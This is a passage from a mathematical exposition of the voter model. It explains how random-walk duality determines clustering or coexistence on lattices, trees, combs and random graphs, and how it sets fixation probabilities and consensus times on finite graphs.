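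The *sampled share* of site *i* is the probability that *i* holds type 1 at time *t*, given the starting configuration. It equals the probability that the lineage of *i*, traced back for a time *t*, ends at a site that started as 1. By Holley and Liggett's convergence theorem, the process tends to the equilibrium *ν*ᵤ exactly when, for every *i*, the average of the sampled share over starting configurations tends to *u* and the average of its square tends to *u*². Together, these conditions mean that the sampled share itself settles at *u*.

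Some starting configurations in three dimensions show what this allows:

- **A checkerboard.** A lineage is eventually as likely to be on one colour as on the other, so the sampled share tends to 1/2 and the process to the equilibrium with density 1/2.
- **All 1s on one side of a plane and all 0s on the other.** A lineage wanders so far that it is eventually as likely to end on either side, wherever it began. Every finite window therefore tends to the same density-1/2 equilibrium, even one that began a million sites inside the 1s.
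- **A single coin toss that makes every site 1 or every site 0.** The average of the sampled share is 1/2, but its square also averages 1/2 instead of 1/4. Nothing ever changes, and the two types never share a lattice.
- **Alternating shells of 1s and 0s around the origin, each far thicker than all the shells inside it.** As *t* grows, the sampled share swings between values near 0 and near 1, and the process has no limit.

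In three or more dimensions, any start with density *u* whose statistics are the same everywhere also leads to *ν*ᵤ, provided it is not a mixture of different starts of this kind, as the single coin toss is. In one and two dimensions, only the average of the sampled share matters, and the limit of that average is the weight of "all 1" in the final mixture.

### The equilibrium in three dimensions

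The figure of 0.66 for neighbouring lineages comes from an integral that Frachebourg and Krapivsky (1996), in *Exact Results for Kinetics of Catalytic Reactions*, also use to solve the voter model on lattices of any dimension. The expected number of visits that a simple random walk makes to its starting point, counting the first, is

$$G=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^3}\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{2\pi}\frac{3\;dq_1\,dq_2\,dq_3}{3-\cos q_1-\cos q_2-\cos q_3}\approx 1.516 .$$

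The walk never returns with probability 1/1.516 ≈ 0.66, and at *u* = 1/2 neighbours differ with half that probability, 0.33. In four dimensions the walk returns with probability only about 0.19, and the probability that neighbours differ rises to about 0.40.

Shared lineages change a rare type's neighbourhood more than a common type's. At *u* = 0.1, a neighbour of a type-1 site shares its lineage with probability 0.34, in which case it is also type 1. Otherwise it is type 1 with probability 0.1. About 41% of the neighbours of a type-1 site are therefore type 1, compared with 10% if the sites were independent. If a game were played in this population, type-1 players would meet their own type far more often than the overall frequencies suggest, even though neither type has any advantage.

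Correlations also decay slowly with distance. The correlation between two sites equals the probability that their lineages ever meet, which in three dimensions is about 0.32/*R* at a large distance *R*. This is only 3% at distance 10, but a large cube contains so many pairs that the correlations add up. Durrett reports Bramson and Griffeath's result that the number of 1s in a cube of side *n* has fluctuations of order *n*^(5/2), compared with *n*^(3/2) for independent sites. For a cube of side 100 at *u* = 1/2, summing the correlations gives a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points in the share of 1s, compared with 0.05 points for independent sites. The two types can therefore coexist in three dimensions without being evenly mixed, and the density in a large sample can differ noticeably from the overall density.

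### How fast the types separate in one and two dimensions

The theorem guarantees clustering in one and two dimensions without giving its speed. We can estimate the speed from the number of times the difference walk visits zero. Start the walk at zero, and let *N*(*t*) be the expected number of visits by time *t*, counting the start. One of these visits is the last, and the probabilities that each visit is the last add up to 1. If most visits come long before *t*, then each is the last with roughly the probability *Q*(*t*) that the walk does not return within a time *t*. Hence

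$$N(t)\,Q(t)\approx 1 .$$

Since the walk is one step from zero after its first jump, *Q*(*t*) is also the probability that two neighbouring lineages have not met. On a line *N*(*t*) grows as √*t*, on a square grid as (ln *t*)/*π*, and in three dimensions it stops at 1.516. The approximation is good in two or more dimensions. On the line it gives the right power of *t* but the wrong constant, and an exact calculation gives *Q*(*t*) ≈ 1/√(*πt*). Starting from *u* = 1/2, neighbours therefore disagree with probability about

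$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi t}}\ \text{ on the line},\qquad \frac{\pi}{2\ln t}\ \text{ on the square grid}.$$

The second formula is accurate only at very large times, because ln *t* grows so slowly that the next term matters. Frachebourg and Krapivsky refine it to π/(2 ln *t* + ln 256), but the constant ln 256 ≈ 5.5 is slightly too small. On the square grid, *N*(*t*) is very close to (ln *t* + ln 16 + 0.577)/*π*, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, and *Q*(*t*) cannot exceed 1/*N*(*t*). The disagreement at *t* = 10,000 can therefore be at most 12.5%, but the published formula gives 13.1%. Replacing ln 256 with 6.7 corrects this. The table uses the corrected value and includes the next small term.

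| Time | Line | Square grid | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 19% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 0.28% | 12% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028% | 9% | 33% |

At *t* = 10,000, about one edge in 350 joins different types on the line, compared with one in eight on the grid. On the line, this fraction halves each time *t* quadruples. On the grid, halving it from its value at *t* = 10,000 requires waiting until *t* is around three billion. The fraction on the grid would not fall to the line's level at *t* = 10,000 until *t* was about 10^240.

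The same estimate works for structures whose dimension is not a whole number. On a fractal, the *spectral dimension* *d*ₛ is defined so that a walk's chance of being at its starting point after *n* steps falls as *n*^(−*d*ₛ/2). If *d*ₛ < 2, then *N*(*t*) grows as *t*^(1 − *d*ₛ/2) and disagreement falls in proportion to 1/*N*(*t*). *Ageing in the exact correlations of the voter model on a fractal* (2026) derives this law and finds that it agrees well with earlier simulations. The ordinary fractal dimension, which measures how the number of sites grows with distance, gives exponents far from the measured ones.

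The descendants of a single site also show the effect of dimension. Suppose every site has its own type at time 0, and call the sites that share a type at time *t* a *family*. Most families soon die out. Bramson and Griffeath, whose results Durrett summarises, found that a given family survives to time *t* with probability close to (ln *t*)/(*πt*) on the square grid and *C*/*t* in three or more dimensions, where *C* is a constant equal to 1/0.66 for *d* = 3. On the line the probability is 1/√(*πt*). The average family size is one site if extinct families count as zero, so the average size of a surviving family is one divided by its probability of survival. At *t* = 10,000 that is about 180 sites on the line, 3,400 on the grid and 6,600 in three dimensions.

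Families are largest in three dimensions, where the types coexist. Coexistence depends on how many families share the same space. By time *t* the members of a family lie within a distance of order √*t* of one another, which is 100 sites at *t* = 10,000. A stretch of 100 sites on the line is too short to hold one average family, while a 100 by 100 square holds about three and a cube of side 100 about 150. This number stays constant over time on the line, grows as ln *t* on the grid and grows as √*t* in three dimensions. In three dimensions a family's sites are thinly scattered among those of many other families, and two neighbours often belong to different ones. Bramson and Griffeath also found that in two or more dimensions the size of a surviving family, divided by its average, tends to an exponential distribution, so a few families are much larger than the rest.

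### Patches without surface tension

On the line with nearest-neighbour copying, clusters grow because each boundary between a 1 and a 0 moves left or right at random, and two boundaries that meet disappear. Each remaining patch contains only 1s or only 0s. The average patch length is 2√(*πt*) when *u* = 1/2, or about 350 sites at *t* = 10,000.

Patches on the square grid have no typical size. Cox and Griffeath (1986), in *Diffusive Clustering in the Two Dimensional Voter Model*, studied the share of 1s in boxes of side *t*^(*c*/2) around the origin, where *c* runs from 1 down to 0. As *t* grows, the share in the box of side √*t* tends to the starting density *u*, and the shares in smaller boxes follow a *Fisher–Wright diffusion* at time ln(1/*c*). This is a random path between 0 and 1 whose variance grows at rate *v*(1 − *v*) when it is at *v*, and which stops when it reaches 0 or 1.

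This clock arises because a two-dimensional walk that starts at distance *R* from zero reaches distance *S* before hitting zero with probability about (ln *R*)/(ln *S*). Two lineages that start *t*^(*c*/2) apart can get about √*t* apart by time *t*, so they avoid each other with probability close to *c*. Two sites at distance *t*^(1/4) therefore disagree half as often as they did at the start, however large *t* is. The diffusion stops at 0 or 1 after a random time, so the width of the patch around a given site is a random power of *t*. Klenke notes that several other models also show this behaviour, known as diffusive clustering, in the critical dimension two.

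In most physical systems that separate into two phases, surface tension holds the patches together. One example is the Ising model, a standard model of magnets, at zero temperature, where a site always adopts the majority type among its neighbours and chooses at random in a tie. Under this rule, bumps in a boundary tend to disappear, and a round bubble of one type shrinks, with its area falling at a steady rate. Voter patches have no surface tension, because the two sites on a mixed edge are equally likely to convert each other whatever the shape of the boundary, so the expected area of a bubble never changes.

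Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001), in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, simulated a bubble with a radius of 180 sites in the voter model. Its boundary became ragged over a width that grew as √*t*, with a standard deviation of about 11 sites at *t* = 256, but the middle of the boundary stayed in place. A large bubble breaks up only when the ragged zone is about as wide as the bubble. From a random start, the grid develops patches of every size up to √*t*, and disagreement falls as 1/ln *t*. Under majority copying the patches are smooth, and disagreement falls faster, as 1/√*t*.

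Dornic and colleagues then asked how much of this depends on the exact copying rule. They made the rates depend on the surrounding sites, which destroys the duality with random walks, and simulated grids of up to 16,384 by 16,384 sites. Disagreement still fell as 1/ln *t* under every rule they tried that kept the density constant on average, and under certain rules that treat the types alike but do not conserve the density. The latter lie exactly on the border between a regime where the types separate quickly, as under majority copying, and one where they stay mixed for good. They offer the general pattern as a conjecture based on these simulations.

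Later work found modifications that move the voter model off this border. *Algebraic coarsening in voter models with intermediate states* (2008) reports that patches acquire an effective surface tension if a site must pass through an intermediate state between the two types. *Effective surface-tension in the noise-reduced voter model* reports the same effect when a site switches only after repeated contact with the other type. In one version of that model, the disagreement fell roughly as *t*^(−0.45) in two dimensions and close to *t*^(−1/2) in three. The ordinary voter model keeps both types in three dimensions, so a modest amount of reinforcement can overturn the outcome that dimension determines under exact copying.

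### Why a two-dimensional simulation can look like coexistence

The logarithmic decay made the two-dimensional result hard to confirm by simulation. Early simulations by Evans and Ray, which Frachebourg and Krapivsky discuss, ran until about *t* = 1,500. The disagreement between neighbours fitted a power law, *t*^(−0.096), or a power of the logarithm, (ln *t*)^(−0.59). Both fits roughly describe the exact curve at the times the simulations reached, although the exact disagreement decays as 1/ln *t* at long times. If the disagreement is *π*/(2 ln *t* + 6.7), it falls at *t* = 1,500 like a power law with exponent −0.094. Measured as a power of ln *t*, the decay there has an exponent of about −0.7, and the exponent does not pass −0.95 until *t* is beyond 10^27. With a power law this flat, doubling the running time lowers the disagreement by only about 6%, so the curve is easy to mistake for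 one that is levelling off.

Running simulations for longer does not remove the difficulty, because a finite grid's small size causes fixation long before the clustering of the infinite model has gone very far. Tartaglia, Cugliandolo and Picco (2015), in *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model*, simulated grids of up to 640 by 640 sites whose opposite sides join. In one run at the largest size, both types were still present at *t* = 524,288, and a single type took over at about *t* = 670,000. Lineages need a time of order 640², or about 410,000, to explore such a grid, and at that time nearly 10% of edges on an infinite grid would still join different types. For that share to fall to 1%, *t* would have to reach about 10^67, and a finite grid would need sides of about 10^33 sites to imitate the infinite one for that long.

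Pictures of the grid do not help much either. Tartaglia and colleagues highlighted the patches that wrapped all the way around the grid and saw them change shape, and even type, for most of the run. A snapshot from the middle of the run shows large ragged regions of both types, with small islands of one inside the other, and no sign that one type will take over.

A better test is to plot the reciprocal of the disagreement against ln *t*. For the square grid, the exact result is very nearly a straight line that rises by 2/*π* ≈ 0.64 for each unit of ln *t*. In three dimensions the plot flattens out at about 3. Tartaglia and colleagues used essentially this method, and their data gave the predicted slope at moderate times. They compared the additive constant with ln 256 ≈ 5.5 and found that it approached that value very slowly. This may be because ln 256 leaves out Euler's constant, which raises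 the value to 6.7 when included.

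## Infinite graphs that are not lattices

On a lattice, we can subtract the positions of two lineages and ask whether the resulting walk returns to zero. On most other graphs, we can't subtract positions, so we have to follow both lineages. On any connected infinite graph, both types can coexist if and only if there are two sites whose lineages have a positive probability of never meeting.

If every pair of lineages is certain to meet, the lattice argument for one and two dimensions still applies, and the model clusters. Suppose instead that the lineages of *x* and *y* have probability *p*(*x*|*y*) > 0 of never meeting. Starting each site as type 1 with probability *u* again leads to a stationary distribution *ν*ᵤ, in which *x* and *y* differ with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*)*p*(*x*|*y*) > 0.

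We still need to show that there are infinitely many sites of each type. Suppose only finitely many sites hold type 1, and add up their numbers of neighbours. Each mixed edge makes an endpoint with *m* neighbours flip at rate 1/*m*, and that flip changes the total by *m*. On average, the edge therefore pushes the total up and down equally fast. Since the total has no drift and cannot fall below zero, it must eventually stop changing, which can happen only once no mixed edges remain and the 1s have died out. Under a stationary distribution, any configuration with both types therefore has infinitely many sites of each.

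### Why the return of one walk does not settle the matter

Let *p*ₜ(*x*, *v*) be the probability that a lineage from *x* is at *v* after time *t*, and let deg(*v*) be the number of neighbours of *v*. Reversing a path changes its probability only by the ratio of the degrees at its two ends, so the probability that two independent walks from *x* are at the same site at time *t* is

$$\sum_v p_t(x,v)^2=\sum_v p_t(x,v)\,p_t(v,x)\,\frac{\deg(v)}{\deg(x)} .$$

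If all degrees are equal, the probability that two independent walks started at *x* are at the same vertex at time *t* is *p*₂ₜ(*x*, *x*), the probability that a single walk is back at its start after time 2*t*. If no degree exceeds some bound *D*, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most *D*. On a transient graph with bounded degrees, two walks therefore spend a finite expected time together, so they eventually stop meeting, and the voter model has coexistence.

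This argument fails without the bound on degrees. Krishnapur and Peres, in *Recurrent graphs where two independent random walks collide finitely often*, join each whole number *n* ≥ 0 to *n* + 1 by 2ⁿ separate paths of two edges. Twice as many paths lead right from *n* as lead left, so every walk drifts to the right and is transient. But two walks drift at the same speed, so the gap between them has no drift and keeps returning to zero. The voter model therefore clusters on this graph, although a lineage may never return to its starting point.

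The converse can fail even with bounded degrees. Two walks on a recurrent graph with bounded degrees have an infinite expected number of meetings, but the actual number can still always be finite. On a graph that looks the same from every site, each meeting is followed by another with the same probability *r*. As with the returns of one walk, an infinite mean then implies that *r* = 1, so the walks meet infinitely often. On an irregular graph, *r* depends on where the walks meet, and a few rare meetings may each lead to so many others that they make the mean infinite.

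### The regular tree

The infinite tree in which every site has *k* neighbours is easy to solve exactly, because only the distance between two lineages matters. When either lineage steps, one of its *k* neighbours is nearer to the other lineage and the remaining *k* − 1 are farther away. The distance therefore falls by one with probability 1/*k* and rises by one with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. If the distance is *r*, the average of (*k* − 1)^(−distance) after the next step is

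$$\frac1k\,(k-1)^{-(r-1)}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,(k-1)^{-(r+1)}=(k-1)^{-r},$$

so this quantity has no drift. It ends at 1 if the lineages meet, and for *k* ≥ 3 it tends to 0 if they never do, because the distance then grows without limit. The probability that they ever meet must therefore equal its starting value, (*k* − 1)^(−*r*). Neighbouring lineages meet with probability 1/(*k* − 1). For *k* = 2 the tree is a line, and they are certain to meet.

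Coexistence also occurs on trees with unequal degrees if every site has at least three neighbours. Each step then moves two lineages farther apart with probability at least 2/3, so lineages at distance *r* meet with probability at most 2^(−*r*). In *Latent Voter Model on Locally Tree-Like Random Graphs*, Huo and Durrett (2016) apply this bound to lineages on random graphs that are locally tree-like.

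The calculation of neighbour correlations in the three-dimensional voter equilibrium carries over to the tree, with 1/(*k* − 1) in place of 0.34. At density *u*, a neighbour of a type-1 site is also type 1 with probability

$$q=\frac{k-2}{k-1}\,u+\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

| Neighbours *k* | Probability that neighbouring lineages meet | *q* | *q* at *u* = 0.1 | *q* at *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | (1 + *u*)/2 | 55% | 75% |
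| 4 | 1/3 | (1 + 2*u*)/3 | 40% | 67% |
| 6 | 1/5 | (1 + 4*u*)/5 | 28% | 60% |

However rare type 1 is, each of its sites has on average more than *k*/(*k* − 1) neighbours of its own type, and so more than one. The correlation depends on more than the number of neighbours. The three-dimensional lattice also has six neighbours per site, but *q* there is 41% at *u* = 0.1, because loops give separated lineages many more ways to meet. The square grid has four neighbours per site and clusters completely. Wang and colleagues give the same formula for *q* from the pair approximation, a method for games on graphs that tracks only pairs of neighbours.

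The tree also reaches its equilibrium quickly. For *k* = 3 and *u* = 1/2, the share of mixed edges falls from 50% to about 27% by time 5 and ends at 25%. Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2022) proved in *Discordant edges for the voter model on regular random graphs* that on large finite random graphs with *k* neighbours per site, this share settles at the tree's value for a long time before the model moves towards fixation.

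### Equilibria that remember where they started

Unlike the three-dimensional lattice, the tree has stationary distributions other than the *ν*ᵤ and their mixtures. Astoquillca starts with type 1 on every site of one branch and type 0 everywhere else. A lineage on the tree eventually stays in one branch permanently, so the probability that a site holds type 1 tends to the probability that its lineage ends up in the branch that started with type 1.

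We can work this out for a branch that begins at site *a*, whose neighbour outside the branch is *b*. Let *s* be the probability that a lineage from *a* ends inside. By symmetry, a lineage from *b* ends inside with probability 1 − *s*. To end inside, it must first reach *a*, which has probability 1/(*k* − 1), and then end inside from there, so 1 − *s* = *s*/(*k* − 1) and *s* = (*k* − 1)/*k*. For *k* = 3, site *a* ends up as type 1 with probability 2/3 and site *b* with probability 1/3. Ten steps further into the branch from *a*, the probability is above 99.9%.

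When the two types start on opposite sides of a plane in the three-dimensional lattice, both sides end in the same even mixture. On a tree where one type starts on a single branch and the other type everywhere else, each side keeps a majority of its original type forever, because lineages traced back from different sites have different chances of ending in the branch.

Astoquillca's theorem for general graphs therefore assumes that any two walks meet only finitely often and that every event that depends only on a walk's distant future has probability 0 or 1. The tree fails the second condition, because the event that a walk ends in a given branch has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If both conditions hold, the extremal stationary distributions are exactly the *ν*ᵤ, as on the lattice.

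### The comb

The comb is the square grid with every horizontal edge deleted except those on one horizontal line, the spine. An infinite vertical tooth passes through each site of the spine. A walk on the comb is recurrent because it moves like a walk on a line both within each tooth, so it is certain to return to the spine, and along the spine itself. But Krishnapur and Peres proved that two walks on the comb meet only finitely often.

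A rough calculation shows why. After *n* steps, a walk is typically at a height of about √*n* on some tooth. It has visited the spine about √*n* times, so it has moved only about *n*^(1/4) sites sideways. Two walks are on the same tooth with probability about *n*^(−1/4) and, if so, at the same height with probability about *n*^(−1/2). The expected number of meetings between times *n* and 2*n* is therefore about *n* · *n*^(−3/4) = *n*^(1/4), which grows without limit.

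These meetings come in bursts, because two walks that meet at height √*n* behave like walks on a line until one of them reaches the spine, and they meet about √*n* more times before that. The probability of any meeting between times *n* and 2*n* is the expected number of meetings divided by the size of a burst, or about *n*^(−1/4). Summed over the powers of 2, these probabilities are finite, so meetings occur in only finitely many of these intervals.

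Astoquillca notes that the proof also works, with minor changes, for lineages that step at random times. The voter model on the comb therefore has coexistence, with one equilibrium for each density, although every lineage is recurrent. A single walk is back at its start after *n* steps with probability of order *n*^(−3/4), so the comb has spectral dimension 3/2. A fractal with this spectral dimension would be expected to show clustering. The estimate used for fractals, *N*(*t*)*Q*(*t*) ≈ 1, assumes that every meeting has about the same chance of being the last, which is false on the comb.

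In *Collisions of Random Walks*, Barlow, Peres and Sousi (2010) proved that if the tooth at distance *x* along the spine has height *x*^θ, two walks meet infinitely often for θ ≤ 1 and finitely often for θ > 1. By the time the walks are at a distance of about *r* along the spine, they have met about *r* times on average. If θ > 1, a typical meeting there is high up a tooth and leads to about *r*^θ more, so the chance of any meeting at this distance is about *r*^(1−θ). The sum of these chances over *r* = 1, 2, 4, 8, … is finite. If θ ≤ 1, a meeting leads to at most about *r* more, and the chance of a meeting stays above a fixed positive value at every scale.

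Adding edges to a recurrent graph can make it transient, and never the reverse. The number of meetings follows no such rule. Barlow and colleagues list four graphs, each contained in the next:

| Graph | Two walks meet |
|---|---|
| Comb with teeth of height *x* | infinitely often |
| Comb with teeth of height *x*² | finitely often |
| Square grid | infinitely often |
| Square grid with a line attached at every site | finitely often |

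Barlow and colleagues studied walks that step at the same moments, whereas the lineages of the voter model step at separate random times. Their argument that the walks meet infinitely often also works for lineages, so the voter model clusters on the comb with short teeth. Astoquillca and Martinez-Arevalo (2026), in *Collisions of random walks in unimodular random graphs*, cite a graph with unbounded degrees on which the difference in timing matters, and they leave open whether it can matter when degrees are bounded.

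### Random infinite graphs

Irregular graphs in applications are usually random, with irregularities spread evenly. An important example is percolation, which keeps each site of a lattice with probability *p* and deletes the rest. In two or more dimensions, if *p* is above a critical value, the remaining sites include exactly one infinite connected piece. In *Contact and voter processes on the infinite percolation cluster*, Bertacchi, Lanchier and Zucca (2009) proved that the voter model on this piece clusters in two dimensions and has coexistence in three or more.

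In three or more dimensions, the piece is transient and its degrees are bounded, so the expected number of meetings is finite. The comb shows that recurrence alone does not settle the two-dimensional case. Bertacchi and colleagues therefore estimated the mean and the mean square of the number of meetings between steps *k* and *k*². The mean grows at least as fast as ln *k*, and the mean square no faster than (ln *k*)². The mean therefore cannot come mainly from rare cases with very many meetings, and two walks have at least a fixed chance of meeting in each of infinitely many successive periods.

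Their model also describes parasites, with *N* on each host. A parasite that dies is replaced by a copy of one from the same host at rate *α* or from a neighbouring host at rate *β*, where *α* + *β* = 1. Two lineages on the same host can be at different parasites, and they separate without merging with probability *Nβ*/(*α* + *Nβ*). With *N* = 25 and *α* = *β*, this probability is 96%. Two lineages that share a host infinitely often are still certain to merge, so a larger *N* slows clustering in two dimensions but does not prevent it.

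Hutchcroft and Peres (2015), in *Collisions of Random Walks in Reversible Random Graphs*, found a general condition that rules out behaviour like the comb's. They consider *reversible* random graphs, in which swapping the starting site of a walk with its position after any number of steps leaves the statistics unchanged. Let *q*₀ be the probability that two walks from the starting site never meet again. Averaged over the graph, the probability that the walks have a last meeting is

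$$E\Big[q_0\cdot\sum_{n\ge 0}p_{2n}\Big],$$

where *p*₂ₙ is the probability that one walk is back at its start after 2*n* steps. On a recurrent graph the sum is infinite, but no probability can exceed 1, so *q*₀ must be zero. Two walks therefore meet infinitely often. The comb escapes this argument because no random choice of starting site makes it reversible. Such a choice would have to give nearly equal weight to every height on the teeth, and there are infinitely many heights.

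Krishnapur and Peres conjectured that two independent random walks meet only finitely often on the incipient infinite cluster of the square grid, a critical percolation cluster conditioned to be infinite. The cluster resembles a comb, with side branches on a backbone. Hutchcroft and Peres disproved the conjecture by showing that the walks meet infinitely often. They also note that on recurrent graphs of this kind, the voter model's only stationary distributions are the two consensus states and their mixtures. Their version of the model copies along every edge at the same rate. Astoquillca and Martinez-Arevalo extended the result to the usual rule, in which every site updates at rate 1.

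Astoquillca and Martinez-Arevalo also proved a counterpart for transient graphs whose degrees may be unbounded. It requires that the degree of the starting site, multiplied by the expected number of visits a walk makes there, has a finite average. The result covers several networks built on points scattered at random in space, such as the network that joins any two points closer than a fixed distance. On the infinite connected piece of that network, the voter model clusters in two dimensions, and in three or more dimensions it has one equilibrium for each density.

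The last example is a fixed random graph in which two lattice sites at distance *r* are joined with probability proportional to *r*^(−*a*) at large distances. When the graph has an infinite connected component, the voter model on that component has coexistence for 1 < *a* < 2 on a line and for 2 < *a* < 4 on a plane. It clusters at *a* = 2 on a line and for *a* ≥ 4 on a plane. These thresholds are the same as for long-range copying on the full lattice, where a site can choose a new distant partner at every update.

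## Finite graphs: which type wins and how long it takes

On a finite connected graph, one type always takes over, even if both would coexist on an infinite version of the graph. Each type's chance of winning and the time to consensus depend on the random walk that lineages follow.

### A weighted count of the types

Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that site *x* copies site *y* when its clock rings, which is also the probability that a lineage at *x* steps to *y*. On a finite connected graph this walk has exactly one stationary distribution *π*, a set of weights that add up to 1 and satisfy Σₓ *π*(*x*)*p*(*x*, *y*) = *π*(*y*). Give each site its weight and add up the weights of the sites that hold type 1:

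$$W_t=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\xi_t(x).$$

When the clock at *x* rings, the type there changes on average by Σ_y *p*(*x*, *y*)ξ(*y*) − ξ(*x*). Every clock rings at rate 1, so the expected rate of change of *W* is

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\Big[\sum_y p(x,y)\,\xi(y)-\xi(x)\Big]=\sum_y\pi(y)\,\xi(y)-\sum_x\pi(x)\,\xi(x)=0 .$$

The expected value of *W* therefore never changes. At fixation *W* is 1 if type 1 has won and 0 if it has lost, so the probability that type 1 wins is the starting value of *W*. Chen, Choi and Cox (2013) prove this in *On the convergence of densities of finite voter models* for any copying rule, including rules under which some sites update more often than others.

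A single 1 at site *x* thus takes over with probability *π*(*x*). We can also see this by tracing lineages back in time. Far enough back, all of them have merged into one, which has wandered for so long that it is at *x* with probability *π*(*x*). The weight *π*(*x*) is therefore the probability that site *x* supplies the winning type, whatever the types are.

On an undirected graph, the weight of a site is its number of neighbours divided by the sum of this number over all sites. In a star with one hub and *N* − 1 outer sites, the hub has *N* − 1 neighbours and the outer sites have *N* − 1 between them, so the hub has weight 1/2. A single mutant at the hub therefore takes over the star with probability 1/2, however large the star is. Every outer site copies the hub each time its clock rings, whereas the hub copies any particular outer site on average once in *N* − 1 rings.

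### Copying, pushing and the 1/N baseline

The hub's advantage depends on which site initiates the update. In *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) compare the voter model with two variants. In one, an edge is chosen uniformly at random, and a random end copies the other. In the other, each site pushes its type onto a random neighbour at rate 1, which is birth-death updating with *w* = 0. On a mixed edge between *x* and *y*, *x* pushes at rate 1/deg(*x*) and *y* at rate 1/deg(*y*). If we weight each site by 1/deg, the expected changes from these two pushes cancel, so the weighted sum is conserved on average.

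For a star of 100 sites the three rules give very different results.

| Rule | Weight of a site proportional to | Hub mutant wins | Outer mutant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from a neighbour | its degree | 50% | 0.51% |
| Random edge | 1 (all sites equal) | 1% | 1% |
| Push onto a neighbour | 1/degree | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The middle row applies beyond the star. Amir, Angel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voter Model stability with respect to conservative noises* that under edge-based updating, each site of any connected graph is equally likely to supply the winning type. The three rules coincide on a graph whose sites all have the same number of neighbours.

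A single mutant placed at a site chosen uniformly at random takes over with probability equal to the average of the *N* weights. Since the weights add up to 1, this probability is 1/*N* on every graph and under all three rules. Wang and colleagues credit Maciejewski with the general result, which evolutionary game theorists use as the neutral baseline for measuring selection.

The baseline depends on placing the mutant uniformly at random. If mutants instead arise when a site takes on a new type, they are still uniformly spread under copying, because every site updates at rate 1, and the baseline remains 1/*N*. Under pushing on the 100-site star, 99 of every 100 births land on the hub, where a mutant has almost no chance of taking over. The average probability is then about 1 in 4,950 instead of 1 in 100, even though neither type has an advantage.

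### From meeting times to consensus times

Consensus among *N* different types occurs when all the lineages have merged, so we first consider two lineages. Let *t*_meet be the average time two independent lineages take to meet when each starts from a site drawn from *π*.

Suppose that a lineage forgets where it started much faster than two lineages meet. The wait for a given pair is then close to exponential, and a pair that has not met yet is no nearer to meeting than it was at the start. With *k* lineages there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and the next merger takes *t*_meet divided by that number. The average time to get from *N* lineages to one is

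$$t_{\text{meet}}\sum_{k=2}^{N}\frac{2}{k(k-1)}=2\,t_{\text{meet}}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big).$$

About half of this is the wait for the last two lineages to merge. With only two types, the time spent with *k* lineages counts only if their ends do not all have the same type, which has probability 1 − *u*^*k* − (1 − *u*)^*k* for a random start of density *u*. For large *N* the sum becomes

$$2\,t_{\text{meet}}\Big[u\ln\frac1u+(1-u)\ln\frac1{1-u}\Big],$$

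or about 1.39 *t*_meet at *u* = 1/2.

Probabilists call this merging process, in which every pair merges at the same rate, Kingman's coalescent. Chen and colleagues show that it describes any fixed number of lineages on a growing sequence of graphs if the largest weight *π*(*x*) tends to zero and the mixing time becomes negligible compared with *t*_meet. The mixing time is how long a lineage's position takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. Under the same conditions, *W* follows the Fisher–Wright diffusion, with *t*_meet as the unit of time. *From Coalescing Random Walks on a Torus to Kingman's Coalescent* (2018) treats the harder case in which a lineage starts from every site of a torus at once.

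### Consensus on a torus

A torus is a box of the lattice whose opposite faces join, so that it has no boundary. We can estimate *t*_meet on a torus of *N* sites from the difference walk. In the long run this walk is equally likely to be at any site, so it spends a fraction 1/*N* of its time at zero. Each visit lasts half a unit of time on average, so visits come at rate 2/*N*. They come in clusters, however, because a walk that has just left zero often comes straight back. If an average cluster contains *G* visits, new clusters start at rate 2/(*GN*), and

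$$t_{\text{meet}}\approx \frac{GN}{2}.$$

In three dimensions, *G* is 1.516, as on the infinite lattice. In two dimensions, visits accumulate until the walk has spread over the whole torus, which takes a time of order *N*, so *G* is about (ln *N*)/*π*. On a ring, the walk takes a time of order *N*² to spread out and returns about *N* times before then, so *G* is of order *N*.

Cox (1989), in *Coalescing Random Walks and Voter Model Consensus Times on the Torus*, turned this kind of reasoning into limit theorems. On a torus with *N* sites, the consensus time is of order *N*² in one dimension, *N* ln *N* in two and *N* in three or more. Visonà (2020), in *Duality and Scaling Properties of Coalescing Random Walks and Voter Model*, reworks the proof and lists the constants in terms of the torus's side length. Expressed in terms of *N*, the average consensus times when every site starts with a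 different type are as follows:

| Graph | Average consensus time | For a million sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | *N*²/6 | 170 billion |
| Two-dimensional torus | (*N* ln *N*)/*π* | 4.4 million |
| Three-dimensional torus | 1.516 *N* | 1.5 million |
| Random graph with 3 neighbours per site | 2*N* | 2 million |
| Complete graph | *N* | 1 million |

The ring doesn't satisfy the second of Chen and colleagues' conditions, because its lineages take as long to become independent of their starting points as they do to meet. Its average time is instead calculated from the movement of the two boundaries of a single patch. The constant for the random graph comes from the tree, where neighbouring lineages have probability 1/2 of never meeting, so a cluster has 2 visits on average.

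Starting from a random arrangement of two types at equal density multiplies the average times by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, except on the ring. For the 640 by 640 grid that Tartaglia and colleagues simulated, the average is then about 1.2 million units of time, so the run in which one type won at 670,000 was faster than average.

### Every regular graph needs the same number of flips

In the table, the ring separates the types most thoroughly and takes by far the longest to reach consensus. This suggests that a long consensus time is a sign of separation rather than mixing, which a short calculation explains.

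Suppose that all sites have the same number of neighbours, so that *W* is just the fraction *v* of sites with type 1. Each flip raises or lowers *v* by 1/*N*, with equal probability. A step of ±*δ* with equal probability lowers the expected value of *v*(1 − *v*) by exactly *δ*², so each flip lowers it by 1/*N*². From an independent start of density *u*, this quantity averages *u*(1 − *u*)(1 − 1/*N*), and it ends at zero. The expected number of flips before fixation is therefore

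$$u(1-u)\,N(N-1),$$

whatever the graph looks like otherwise. For a million sites and *u* = 1/2, that is 250 billion flips on a ring, on a torus and on the complete graph alike.

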